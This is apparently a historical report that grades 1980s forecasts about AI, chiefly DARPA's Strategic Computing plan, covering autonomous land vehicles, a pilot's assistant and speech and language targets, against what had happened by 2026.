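# 1980s forecasts of AI's effects on war, work and society, graded against what happened

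## AI in the 1980s and how to grade its forecasts

During the 1980s, governments, AI researchers and economists published forecasts of how artificial intelligence would affect warfare, employment and daily life. Many gave dates and numbers, and most of the dates have now passed, so anyone can check them. Checking them fairly requires rules for deciding when a forecast was right and some idea of what people in 1983 meant by AI, which differs a good deal from what the term covers in 2026.

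In the 1980s, most of the money in AI went to expert systems, programs that reach conclusions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules obtained from human specialists. They hardly learned at all, unlike present systems, which learn from very large collections of text, images and other data.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose a garage owns a system with three rules:

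1. If the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and is less than a year old, then the charging circuit is faulty.
3. If the charging circuit is faulty and the drive belt is intact, then replace the alternator.

A mechanic types in that the starter is silent, the headlights are dim, the battery is six months old and the belt is intact. The first two facts satisfy rule 1, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its facts. That new fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, whose result satisfies rule 3. Programmers call this forward chaining, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it the same way: if A then B, if B then C, A is true, therefore C. The program can also run backward, starting from the question of whether to replace the alternator. It finds the rule whose conclusion answers that question and prompts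 the mechanic only for the facts needed by that rule and the rules leading to it. The program has no representation of what a car is, so if the real trouble is a corroded cable, it will miss it until somebody writes a rule about cables.

Specialists are seldom certain, so the designers of MYCIN, a 1970s program for medical diagnosis, gave its rules a number between −1 and +1 for the strength of the inference. One rule in *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on how MYCIN works, infers the class of an unidentified organism with a strength of 0.8 if the organism is rod-shaped, aerobic and negative on a standard stain.

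The approach came from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how his team interviewed the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi and turned their habits of analysis into rules. The resulting program, DENDRAL, identified molecules from laboratory spectra. Feigenbaum concluded that success depended above all on the amount and quality of the knowledge put in. Putting it in took a lot of labour. MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years to produce, and the work had to start again for every new field. Still, by the mid-1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON, an expert system for configuring its computers to customers' orders, was saving it $40 million a year.

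### The boom and its end

Expert systems existed before 1980, so they alone do not explain why AI attracted money and attention when it did. Cheap microelectronics were part of the explanation. Feigenbaum had begun DENDRAL on a machine with about 130 kilobytes of memory, but by the early 1980s new chip-design methods made it plausible that computing power would soon no longer be the obstacle. Politics mattered at least as much. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers for AI, when Japanese cars and electronics were already beating American ones. The Reagan administration was rearming against the Soviet Union, and the Falklands War of 1982 had shown how vulnerable an industrial power's forces could be to "smart" weapons. In October 1983 DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, a programme to build machine intelligence for military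 use, and over ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research.

The recession of 1981–82 did little to increase laboratory budgets, but it pushed American unemployment to 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest rate since the 1930s. People who forecast in 1983 how computers would affect jobs were writing for readers who had just seen many jobs disappear.

Historians disagree about how far the technology itself drove events. Roland and Shiman take seriously both the view that the technology was ripe and the view that the moment was political. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) strongly favours the political explanation. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum praised the Japanese project in a keynote speech in Tokyo, then came home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger it posed. His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck called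 for a large American programme in response. Garvey treats such forecasts as promises and threats made to obtain funding, and he points out that the Japanese project had no plans for commercial products. His reading fits people who were seeking research money better than it fits the economists who forecast job losses, since they had no laboratories to fund.

The boom faltered in the late 1980s. Companies that sold special computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, lost their market to more powerful general-purpose workstations, and start-ups failed to deliver products as fast as their investors expected. The computer scientist Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, and its budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz thought that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow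 cases, with no general principle behind them, so success in one field did little to help in the next. Strategic Computing had ended by 1993 without producing the machine intelligence it had promised, and its managers had turned to faster computers instead. People in the field call such a collapse of funding and confidence an "AI winter". A winter does not settle whether a forecast was right, because a forecast for 2000 could still come true despite the weak market of 1988.

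### What counts, and the six grades

A forecast qualifies for grading if it appeared in print in the 1980s and has a resolution criterion, meaning an observable fact that decides whether it came true. Forecasts written in that decade but printed later also qualify, but each carries a note of the delay, because an author or editor may have altered the text with hindsight.

This report grades each forecast separately on the direction, size, date and cause of the change it predicted, because a single verdict would hide too much. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1985 that machines would sort half of a country's post by 1995 because sorters' wages would rise. Machines actually reached that share in 2001 because of cheap cameras, while wages stayed flat. The forecaster was right about the direction and size but wrong about the date and cause. The error about the cause matters to anyone who wants to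 reuse the reasoning.

It also helps to grade predictions about a technology separately from predictions about its effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A 1980s author who foresaw the office computer but misjudged its effects on offices therefore gets a separate grade for each prediction.

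The overall grade depends on direction, size and timing, and the verdict on mechanism stands beside it.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The event came by the stated date and at roughly the stated size |
| Right but late | The event came as described, after the stated date |
| Partly right | The direction was right but the size was well off, or only some parts of the forecast came true |
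| Wrong | The opposite happened, or the date passed and the event had still not come by December 2026 |
| Not yet due | The stated date lies after December 2026 |
| Cannot be graded | No observable fact would settle it, or a condition it depended on never held |

The same table applies to sceptics' forecasts. A forecast that machines would not do something by 2000 is right if they were not doing it by then, even if it seemed dull at the time.

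### Measuring lateness

"Right but late" can describe a forecast that missed by a few months or by half a century. The delay ratio measures how late the event was by dividing the years it took, counted from the forecast, by the years forecast. In an invented example, someone forecasts in 1983 that a machine will exist by 1992, and it appears in 2005. It took 22 years instead of 9, so the ratio is 22/9, or about 2.4. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio below 1 means it happened early. Dividing is fairer than counting the years of delay, because thirteen years late is a bad miss on a nine-year forecast but a fairly good result on a forty-year one (53/40, or about 1.3). The ratio is harsh on short forecasts, since a one-year forecast scores 3 if the event takes three years.

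A forecast's grade also depends on what counts as the event. A technology's first demonstration can come decades before its routine use, and a forecaster's admirers will tend to pick the demonstration. Graders have to use the forecast's original wording to decide which one counts.

If a forecast event has not happened, there is no arrival date from which to calculate the ratio, so only a minimum can be given. If the machine forecast in 1983 for 1992 still did not exist in 2026, the ratio would be at least 43/9, or 4.8, and would rise every year.

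Forecasts that have not yet come true make averages misleading. Suppose three forecasts from 1983 all pointed to 1993. One came true in 1995 (a ratio of actual to predicted wait of 1.2), one in 2003 (2.0), and one has not come true by 2026 (at least 4.3). The mean of the two finished cases is 1.6. Including the third at its minimum raises the mean to 2.5, which is still too low. Leaving out unfinished cases removes the forecasts with the longest delays, so the average makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median is more reliable because it is 2.0 here regardless of when, or whether, the third event happens.

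### Plans, conditions and famous failures

Some of the most precise dates of the decade come from documents written to raise money. The clearest case is the Strategic Computing plan, whose origins Roland and Shiman reconstruct. DARPA's director wanted time lines and milestones to show Congress. The head of the agency's computing office, who had conceived the programme, thought it unrealistic to aim such research at specific applications fixed in advance. He supplied the time lines on condition that the document carry no author's name. He asked experts, most of them from the community DARPA already funded, where their fields might stand in five or ten years "with appropriate funding", and asked them to be ambitious but realistic. The finished plan included a warning that its charts were not a fixed schedule.

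The plan's dates were part belief, part target and part sales pitch, and nobody can now separate the three. Leaving them out would be too generous, because they were in the plan to show Congress what the money would buy. They are therefore graded like other forecasts, but labeled as plans. A missed date is good evidence against relying on such plans, but weaker evidence about what the engineers privately expected.

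The phrase about funding also makes these conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met. Other conditions are common too, such as a forecast of job losses that may assume the working week stays the same length. A grader first has to find out whether the condition held, and the answer may vary within one programme. Strategic Computing was set to triple DARPA's annual support for AI, from $14 million to $44 million. But the part of the programme that built new kinds of computer got $24 million in 1986, not the $40 million hoped for. The shortfall partly excuses missed hardware dates from those years, but not missed AI dates. Where a condition was only partly met, the grader has to judge whether the shortfall was large enough to explain the miss.

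Grading only the forecasts people remember would bias the results. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Roland and Shiman quote the remark, as do Garvey and Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, one of several earlier reviews of the subject. A sample built from famous remarks would make the whole field look as confident as Simon. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, warned that without a systematic choice one ends up with the people who were right or the people who were spectacularly wrong. The best available remedy is to grade whole lists wherever an author published one, and to look deliberately for cautious forecasts. This only partly corrects the bias, because dull forecasts went out of print faster and some are lost.

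### Two precedents

The most useful earlier exercise of this kind is *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), which graded forecasts from *The Year 2000* (1967). In that book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

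About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation for months or years among the worst. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Albright asked whether Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict than other fields.

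Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted the ratings but doubted how much they prove. No one in 1967 had polled other experts on the same hundred items, so we can't tell which successes were obvious at the time. Many items were also vague. The judges agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers but split over "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Such disagreement is a good reason to decide how a forecast will be judged before looking at the outcome.

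Muehlhauser also tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been, and his difficulty shows why modern scoring rules are of little use on old forecasts. The usual rule, the Brier score, requires the forecaster to state a probability. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

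Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser had to infer from a second list, of "less likely" innovations, that they put every item on the first above 83 per cent. If one assumes 90 per cent for every item, and 45 of the hundred came true, the Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50 per cent, but it depends on a guess about what they meant. Forecasters of the 1980s mostly wrote "will", "could" or "by the 1990s", and a score based on percentages assigned to those words would grade the person who assigned them.

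The other precedent is from 1983, when Arthur Samuel reviewed his earlier predictions at an international conference of AI researchers. Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, had published *The Banishment of Paper-Work* in 1964, with predictions for 1984. *AI Magazine* reprinted it in June 1983. His conference paper, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel 1983), was critical of his own predictions.

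Samuel's hardware predictions did well. He had expected computers to be 100 to 1,000 times as fast, a hundredth of the size and much cheaper, and they were. He had also foreseen small personal machines that would double as terminals to large central ones. But he had expected that within twenty years computers would learn from experience and people would be able to converse with them, and on this he said he had been "completely wrong". He said his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as when he made them. Albright's panel found a similar split across technology as a whole, but Samuel's falls within computing. Samuel chose which of his own predictions to discuss, so his account is not a full count of his successes and failures. Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed* was also selective. It picked out his prediction of films on demand,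 and a reader who saw only the headline would think he was a remarkably accurate forecaster.

The same predictions would get different grades in 2026. Samuel had predicted that every film ever made would be available within twenty years. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, 43 years after the forecast, which gives a delay ratio of about 2.2, though no service offers every film. Open-ended conversation with a computer reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, a ratio of 2.9. Predictions that were plainly wrong in 1983 now count as right but late, so every grade needs a fixed cut-off date. Samuel's explanation for his failure has held up better than the forecast. At the height of enthusiasm for expert systems, he told his audience that transferring knowledge from specialists into programs was mostly application engineering, and that machines would not converse properly until researchers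 treated conversation as something to be learned, as a child learns it. He gave no date for this, and he declined to predict the state of AI research in 2000, leaving that to his audience.

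## Vehicles that drive themselves

DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing on 28 October 1983 under the title *New-Generation Computing Technology*. The planners wanted a broad stock of "machine intelligence technology" for American defence and industry, and to demonstrate it on real military problems. Near the start, they used a story from a then-recent conflict to show what they thought was wrong with existing computers. Four planes flying as a group split in four directions as they came over the horizon. A radar that tracked aircraft automatically aimed at the middle of the group, jittered and lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers had to write and test it at home and fly it to the radar sites, which took several days.

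The planners chose three military applications so demanding that work on them would "pull" the technology forward. These were a land vehicle that drives itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for the commander of a carrier group. The vehicle needed machine vision, vision needed new kinds of computer, and the computers needed better chips, so a date for the vehicle implied dates for all three. DARPA's computing office would lead, companies would build the applications, and universities would do much of the research.

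The plan's summary puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, while a later chapter puts it at $500 million. The plan set yearly budgets only for the first three years, of $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. Two more years at the third year's rate would bring the total to $595 million, so the higher figure is probably the intended one. The planners based the estimate on the number of people they expected to need, which was about ten new research communities for the technology and five to ten for applications, each with at least a hundred professionals.

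### The vehicle on paper

The planners asked readers to imagine a reconnaissance vehicle that could travel up to 50 km across country from one designated point to another. It would plan a route from a digital map, change the route when its sensors found obstacles, and use landmarks to work out where it was. It would do all this while moving at up to 60 km/h. On arrival it would identify targets and report them.

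An expert system with about 6,500 rules would handle navigation, firing 7,000 rules a second. (A rule "fires" when the program examines it and responds to it.) Expert systems in 1983 averaged 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second, so the planners needed about three times as many rules running roughly a hundred times as fast. The planners set separate milestones for vision, dated by US fiscal year, which ends on 30 September.

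| Fiscal year | What the vision system should do |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Model and recognise simple terrain with crude objects |
| 1988 | Recognise landmarks and match them with maps in simple terrain |
| 1990 | Do the same for landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, using rich descriptions of objects |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment |

The vehicle also had a target for each year. Leighty and Lane (1985), writing from the army's side in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, listed targets that rose from 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h in 1985 to 20 km through woodland and 50 km on paved and unpaved roads, at up to 50 km/h, in 1990. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) instead gives the 1990 road speed as 80 km/h. Leighty and Lane give the 1986 course as 5 km, but Lowrie, Thomas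 and colleagues (1985), the engineers building the vehicle, give it as 20 km in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*.

Roland and Shiman report that Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications for DARPA, asked experienced vision researchers what dates would be reasonable. He thought their answers far too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strenuously, and the published schedule was a compromise that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers considered too optimistic.

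### Scaling up from a corridor

The planners based their computing estimates on a university robot that found its way down a corridor with obstacles. After each metre, the robot analysed the scene again, which took 15 minutes of computing. A person walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, so a robot moving at walking pace would need a computer about 1,300 times as fast. The planners rounded this to three orders of magnitude. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so it would need a computer about 15,000 times as fast (900 × 16.7).

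The plan does not show the rest of its calculation, but it can be roughly reconstructed. A similar robot at Stanford, Hans Moravec's Cart, took about ten minutes to move a metre on a processor that ran a million instructions a second, according to the National Research Council. If the corridor robot had a comparable computer, a vehicle at 60 km/h would need about 15 billion instructions a second. That is within the plan's first estimate for vision, 10 to 100 billion. The most powerful conventional computers of the day ran 30 to 40 million.

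Eleven pages later, the planners gave a second, much higher estimate. They wrote that vision would need a trillion operations a second to meet the project's long-range aims, because scenes would be more complex and the vehicle would have other tasks to perform on the way. They called this a million-fold improvement, but they also put affordable machines at just under 100 million operations a second, which makes the gap about 10,000-fold. The million-fold figure is correct only if the starting point is as slow as the Cart's processor.

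Scaling of this kind is valid only if the laboratory method already works and just has to run faster. Outdoors, the Cart travelled about 15 metres before its program went wrong, usually because it was tracking the edges of shadows. A computer 15,000 times as fast would not have corrected that error.

The figures were reasonable estimates of the hardware needed, though. DARPA's vehicle had about 100 million instructions a second on board when the programme ended, a hundredth of the plan's lowest figure. The Pentagon's Demo II vehicles had 4.4 billion in 1996. An undated article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes later robot vehicles that had 20 billion floating-point operations a second and could follow poorly defined dirt trails at about 32 km/h while avoiding obstacles. The units differ, so the comparison is loose, but the lower estimate was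 about right for that kind of driving and the estimate of a trillion was about fifty times too high.

### On the road near Denver

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the $10.6 million, 42-month contract to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a colour video camera and later a laser scanner that measured distances up to 20 metres ahead.

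To follow a road, the software separated the road from its surroundings in the camera image and traced the road's edges. It used the edges to calculate a line of centre points, which it placed on a three-dimensional grid. A second program compared this model of the road with the previous ones, rejected it if it looked unreliable, and plotted a path. A third program steered. By late 1985 each image took 1.75 seconds to process, so at 10 km/h the vehicle travelled almost five metres before it had a new path.

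| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h, at least 75 per cent of it by vision | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (3.5 km/h), 870 m of it by vision |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a road with sharp corners, entirely by vision | Passed |
| 1986 | 20 km/h on a road with obstacles | 10 km/h over 4 km; avoiding obstacles had to wait until 1987 |
| From August 1987 | Open country at up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h; about 75 per cent of runs completed |
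| November 1987 | Road at up to 20 km/h, averaging 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14, and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle kept fairly close to its early schedule, but only in dry weather and daylight. Roland and Shiman report that its behaviour changed from day to day. In autumn, glare from the low sun on polished pebbles in the tarmac interfered with the camera. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt left by other vehicles also caused trouble. The University of Maryland, which supplied the first vision software, wrote several road-following programs. One worked only on flat ground, the next handled hills but not curves, and a version that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

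The demonstrations also worked against the plan to use the vehicle to draw new technology out of the universities. The research contracts came late, and MIT signed its contract only in August 1985, three months after the first public run. Martin Marietta could not risk failing in front of the press, so it chose proven components and tuned them to the next test. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the new technology it was meant to encourage. That judgement is a little severe, since by 1987 the vehicle was running software from Carnegie Mellon and Hughes and had received one of the programme's new parallel computers.

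### Open country, and the end of the project

In August 1987 a team from Hughes took the vehicle off the road near Denver, where it became the first to cross open country using a map and its own sensors. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) describes two experiments in which the vehicle avoided known and unknown obstacles. Over the next year it made runs of several kilometres past gullies, scrub oaks and rock outcrops. At its best it met its target of 5 km/h, while a person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

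The National Research Council explains why it could not go much further. The program that detected obstacles on roads assumed that the ground was flat and treated anything sticking up from it as an obstacle, but open ground is rarely flat. Dense bushes registered as solid objects even though the vehicle could have pushed through them, and ditches were hard to detect. The vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles at least two to three feet high, so the team chose routes without smaller ones that might damage it. The runs therefore show what the vehicle could do on selected routes, a choice that a military scout would not have.

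On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon criticised it as "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers used it. The army showed little interest because it did not yet have a requirement for robot combat vehicles, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. By then the programme's managers had also given up on the goals of reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993 and running vision at a trillion instructions a second.

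The Good Science Project, a group that writes about research funding, reports that DARPA's yearly budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began, so a shortage of money does not excuse the missed vision milestones. The missed 1990 driving target is easier to excuse, because DARPA stopped trying to meet it.

### From Navlab to driverless taxis

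Carnegie Mellon had been building its own research vehicle, Navlab, away from the press. It was a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate students, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. The university's decisive contribution was ALVINN, a neural network, which is a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs match examples. ALVINN learned to steer from examples of a person driving, without written rules for what a road looks like. The National Research Council credits it with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to over 80 km/h by 1991.

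Progress was slower off the road. In 1996 the Demo II vehicles reached about 32 km/h across country when the only obstacles were foam rocks 1.5 metres high. Their speed fell to 13 km/h with obstacles of about 40 cm and to 5 km/h with obstacles of about 20 cm, because the cameras could not detect small objects far enough ahead.

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross the Californian desert by itself. None finished, and AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics* records that Carnegie Mellon's entry covered 7.4 miles before it left the course and stuck on an obstacle. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile (212 km) course. DefenceTalk reported that four finished on 8 October 2005 and the fifth the next day, on a route that included tunnels, mountain switchbacks, dry lake beds and stretches on and off the road. Stanford's car, Stanley, won within the ten-hour limit,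 so it averaged at least 21 km/h. By then at least one close observer was too pessimistic, since a writer at Defense Industry Daily had not expected such a result before 2010.

In some respects, the race was easier than the mission in the 1983 plan. DARPA gave the teams the route beforehand as a list of waypoints, and the vehicles used satellite positioning where the planners had expected them to rely on landmarks. Crossing ground without a track was still a research problem years later. In *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009) called their small robot very robust because it could usually reach a goal several hundred metres away, using cameras as its main sensor.

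Driving on roads proved easier. In 2007 DARPA held a third contest, this time in a mock town where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and Carnegie Mellon won. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Military ground vehicles have advanced less. In Ukraine both armies use them to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but human operators steer most of them by remote control. DARPA was still funding research on fast off-road driving in the 2020s.

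### The grades

The resolution criterion, taken from the plan's own example, is that a vehicle travels 50 km across country between two designated points without human help. The date, 1992, comes from the final vision milestone. How much of the mission the criterion should include remains open.

On a loose reading, only the driving counts, and a rough desert course with a route supplied in advance is enough. The 2005 race met that standard, but it took 22 years instead of nine, a delay ratio of 2.4 (3.1 if measured against the 1990 driving target). On a strict reading, the vehicle must also choose its own way over unfamiliar ground, reach speeds near 60 km/h, and find and report targets in a changing scene. No army has publicly shown a ground vehicle that does all this in one mission, so the ratio is at least 43/9, or 4.8, though one well-documented trial could change that grade.

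| Forecast | Due | What settles it | Delay ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision for crude objects in simple terrain | 1986 | The vehicle steers round bins, 1987 | 1.3 | Right but late |
| 50 km of rough country, driving only | 1992 | Five vehicles finish the desert race, 2005 | 2.4 | Right but late |
| The whole reconnaissance mission | 1992 | Nothing by December 2026 | At least 4.8 | Wrong |

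The strict reading is closer to the planners' words, since they described a scout and not a racing car. Driverless taxis do not fulfil the forecast because they depend on roads and detailed maps, although city driving is in many ways harder than what the planners had in mind. The vision milestones for 1988 and 1990 were also met late. The Denver vehicle never had enough computing power to recognise landmarks, and in 1996 Demo II was still mistaking clumps of grass for obstacles. Present vision systems can do both tasks, but no single event marks when they became able to, so neither milestone gets a ratio.

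### Hardware or method

There is a case for blaming the hardware. Leighty and Lane reported that at 10 km/h the image processor was almost at its limit and could not analyse the video and laser data together. Cross-country speed depended on the sensors' range and how long the computers took to process their data. A faster computer would have let the vehicle drive faster over ground it could already interpret.

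Comparisons between vehicles, however, suggest that method mattered more than computing power. In the late 1980s a German van from the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with twelve small processors. Together they ran about 120 million instructions a second, hardly more than the American vehicle could. The van's designers had exploited the regularity of a motorway and left out obstacle detection. In 1987 a stereo vision system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which measured distance by comparing two images, needed two and a half hours of computing for every six metres of travel. By 1990 the laboratory had one that produced a new range image every two seconds, using a simpler technique that most specialists had dismissed as too slow and unreliable. Some of that gain may have come from better processors, but the National Research Council treats the technique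 as the breakthrough. Roland and Shiman likewise found that, of all the AI work in Strategic Computing, vision gained least from vastly greater computing power.

The main obstacle was therefore the method, and Strategic Computing is graded wrong on mechanism. The plan predicted that thousands of hand-written rules running on much faster computers would do the driving. ALVINN, which raised road speeds from 20 to over 80 km/h, was a neural network, a technique the plan had discounted. Neural networks did not fully solve the problem in the 1990s either. A network that had learned a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

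## The pilot's assistant and the carrier commander's planning system

The other two applications in the 1983 plan left a person in charge. The Pilot's Associate would advise a fighter pilot, and the battle management system would advise the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Both needed expert systems, speech recognition and programs that could understand English, and the planners set targets for all three. Neither application relied on machine vision. A forecast like this can come true at three levels: a component may work on its own, the complete system may work in tests, and forces may use it in combat. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, so each needs its own grade.

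### Two advisers on paper

The planners wrote that pilots in combat faced more data and more switches than they could handle. The 1983 plan describes an assistant that would take over routine chores and act on its own where the pilot had arranged it beforehand. Each pilot would train the assistant, so that if enemy fire damaged a wing, for example, it might reset the controls to the sensitivity that pilot preferred. It would hold tactics from experienced pilots to help a novice through the first day of combat, detect the early signs of a failing part, and pass some of what it had learned to the assistants in other aircraft. The pilot would talk to it, and it would answer in speech and pictures.

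The planners listed nine knowledge bases, on subjects ranging from the aircraft to the enemy's defences. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, more than the average expert system then had. The computer would have to process them perhaps 100 times as fast as existing machines did. The planners also intended to measure combat performance with and without the assistant on instrumented flight ranges, which would have been an excellent way to grade the forecast if the system had got that far.

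The commander's system had more steps to carry out than the pilot's assistant. It would draw up a picture of the battle area, form hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. It would then propose courses of action, run a very fast simulation of each, and compare the outcomes by how well they protected the fleet, how much they damaged the enemy and how well they fitted the rules of engagement. Once the commander had chosen, it would write and send out the operation plan, then compare real events with the simulated ones. After each phase of fighting, it would revise its own rules.

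The planners estimated that this would take 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, roughly 300 times the speed of the most powerful conventional computers. They acknowledged that no existing system directly helped anyone generate options or weigh uncertain outcomes.

### The component targets

The planners treated speech as two problems. A pilot needs few words but must speak through a face mask that distorts the voice, under acceleration of several g and in noise of up to 115 decibels. A command centre is fairly quiet but needs a vocabulary of thousands of words. The planners dated the speech and language targets by fiscal year but gave the expert-system target no date of its own, so the table uses 1993, when the plan's charts end.

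| Due | Target | What settles it | Delay ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Speech: 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise | A 200-word system on F-16s, by 1987 | At most 1.3 | Right but late |
| 1988 | Speech: sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in quiet | 1,000 words from any speaker, 1987 | 0.8 | Right |
| 1989 | Speech: 200 words from any speaker in severe noise and high stress | The F-16 system had the vocabulary, but there is no evidence that it worked for any speaker | None | Partly right |
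| 1992 | Speech: 10,000 words from any speaker, with natural grammar | Systems running by the end of the programme, 1993 | 1.1 | Right but late |
| 1986 | Language: commands and questions to a database or expert system | The navy's IRUS, August 1986 | 1.0 | Right |
| 1988 | Language: paragraph-length text in one field, such as intelligence on air threats | Large language models, about 2022 | 7.8 | Right but late |
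| 1990 | Language: a planning assistant that converses about a task | The TRAINS research system, 1995 | 1.7 | Right but late |
| 1993 | Language: a system for many users that understands streams of text and supports planning | Large language models, about 2023 | 4.0 | Right but late |
| 1993 | Expert systems: 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second | No such military system publicly known by December 2026 | At least 4.3 | Wrong |

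Speech recognition did best. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA had stopped funding the field by 1976 for lack of progress, but in 1978 and 1979 researchers found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than they had believed. DARPA's researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds plus silence. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model that takes its probabilities from recorded speech, estimated which sounds a speaker had most likely made. Because words such as "right" and "write" sound the same, a second model counted which words tended to follow which. If "turn right" was common in the samples and "turn write" never occurred, the program chose "right".

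Carnegie Mellon's system recognised 250 words from any speaker in January 1986. By 1987 it could recognise 1,000 with 95 per cent accuracy, ahead of schedule. It did so without adapting to each speaker, which the target had allowed. If errors are independent, a system that gets 95 per cent of words right will get every word of a ten-word order right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Roland and Shiman give its speed as "10 times real time", which in speech research normally means ten seconds of computing for each second of speech. The Good Science Project says that it ran in real time, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

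Accuracy also depended heavily on rules about word order. In results published in 1990, SPHINX, Carnegie Mellon's 1,000-word speech recognition system, was 94 per cent accurate when these rules narrowed its choice at each point to the equivalent of 60 equally likely words. Without any such rules, its accuracy fell to 71 per cent.

Roland and Shiman give no error rate for the 10,000-word systems of the early 1990s. In DARPA's tests of that period, the best programs with 20,000-word vocabularies still got more than one word in ten wrong on newspaper sentences read aloud. Products came a little later. In a review of its successes, DARPA (1997) describes a telephone service from the broker Charles Schwab that recognised more than 13,000 names of securities in the main American accents. It also describes a device, in use by soldiers in Bosnia, that produced the Serbo-Croatian or Russian equivalents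 of set English phrases spoken into a headset. If the 1992 target counts as met only once a product was in everyday use, its delay ratio is about 1.6.

Language programs worked well when the subject was very narrow. IRUS, which let naval officers question a database in English, had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including ship names and naval terms. In 1986 another program, PROTEUS, successfully processed the navy's reports of equipment failures, but only for air compressors. Loosely interpreted, this met the 1988 target early. But the planners wanted a text system to store the key events in what it read and retrieve them with at least 95 per cent accuracy. When DARPA tested such programs on news reports about terrorism in 1991, the best found little more than half of the facts they were supposed to extract. Conversation proved easier than reading, at least on a very narrow subject. TRAINS,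 from the University of Rochester, let people plan rail journeys by talking to it, and did not have to process text written for another purpose.

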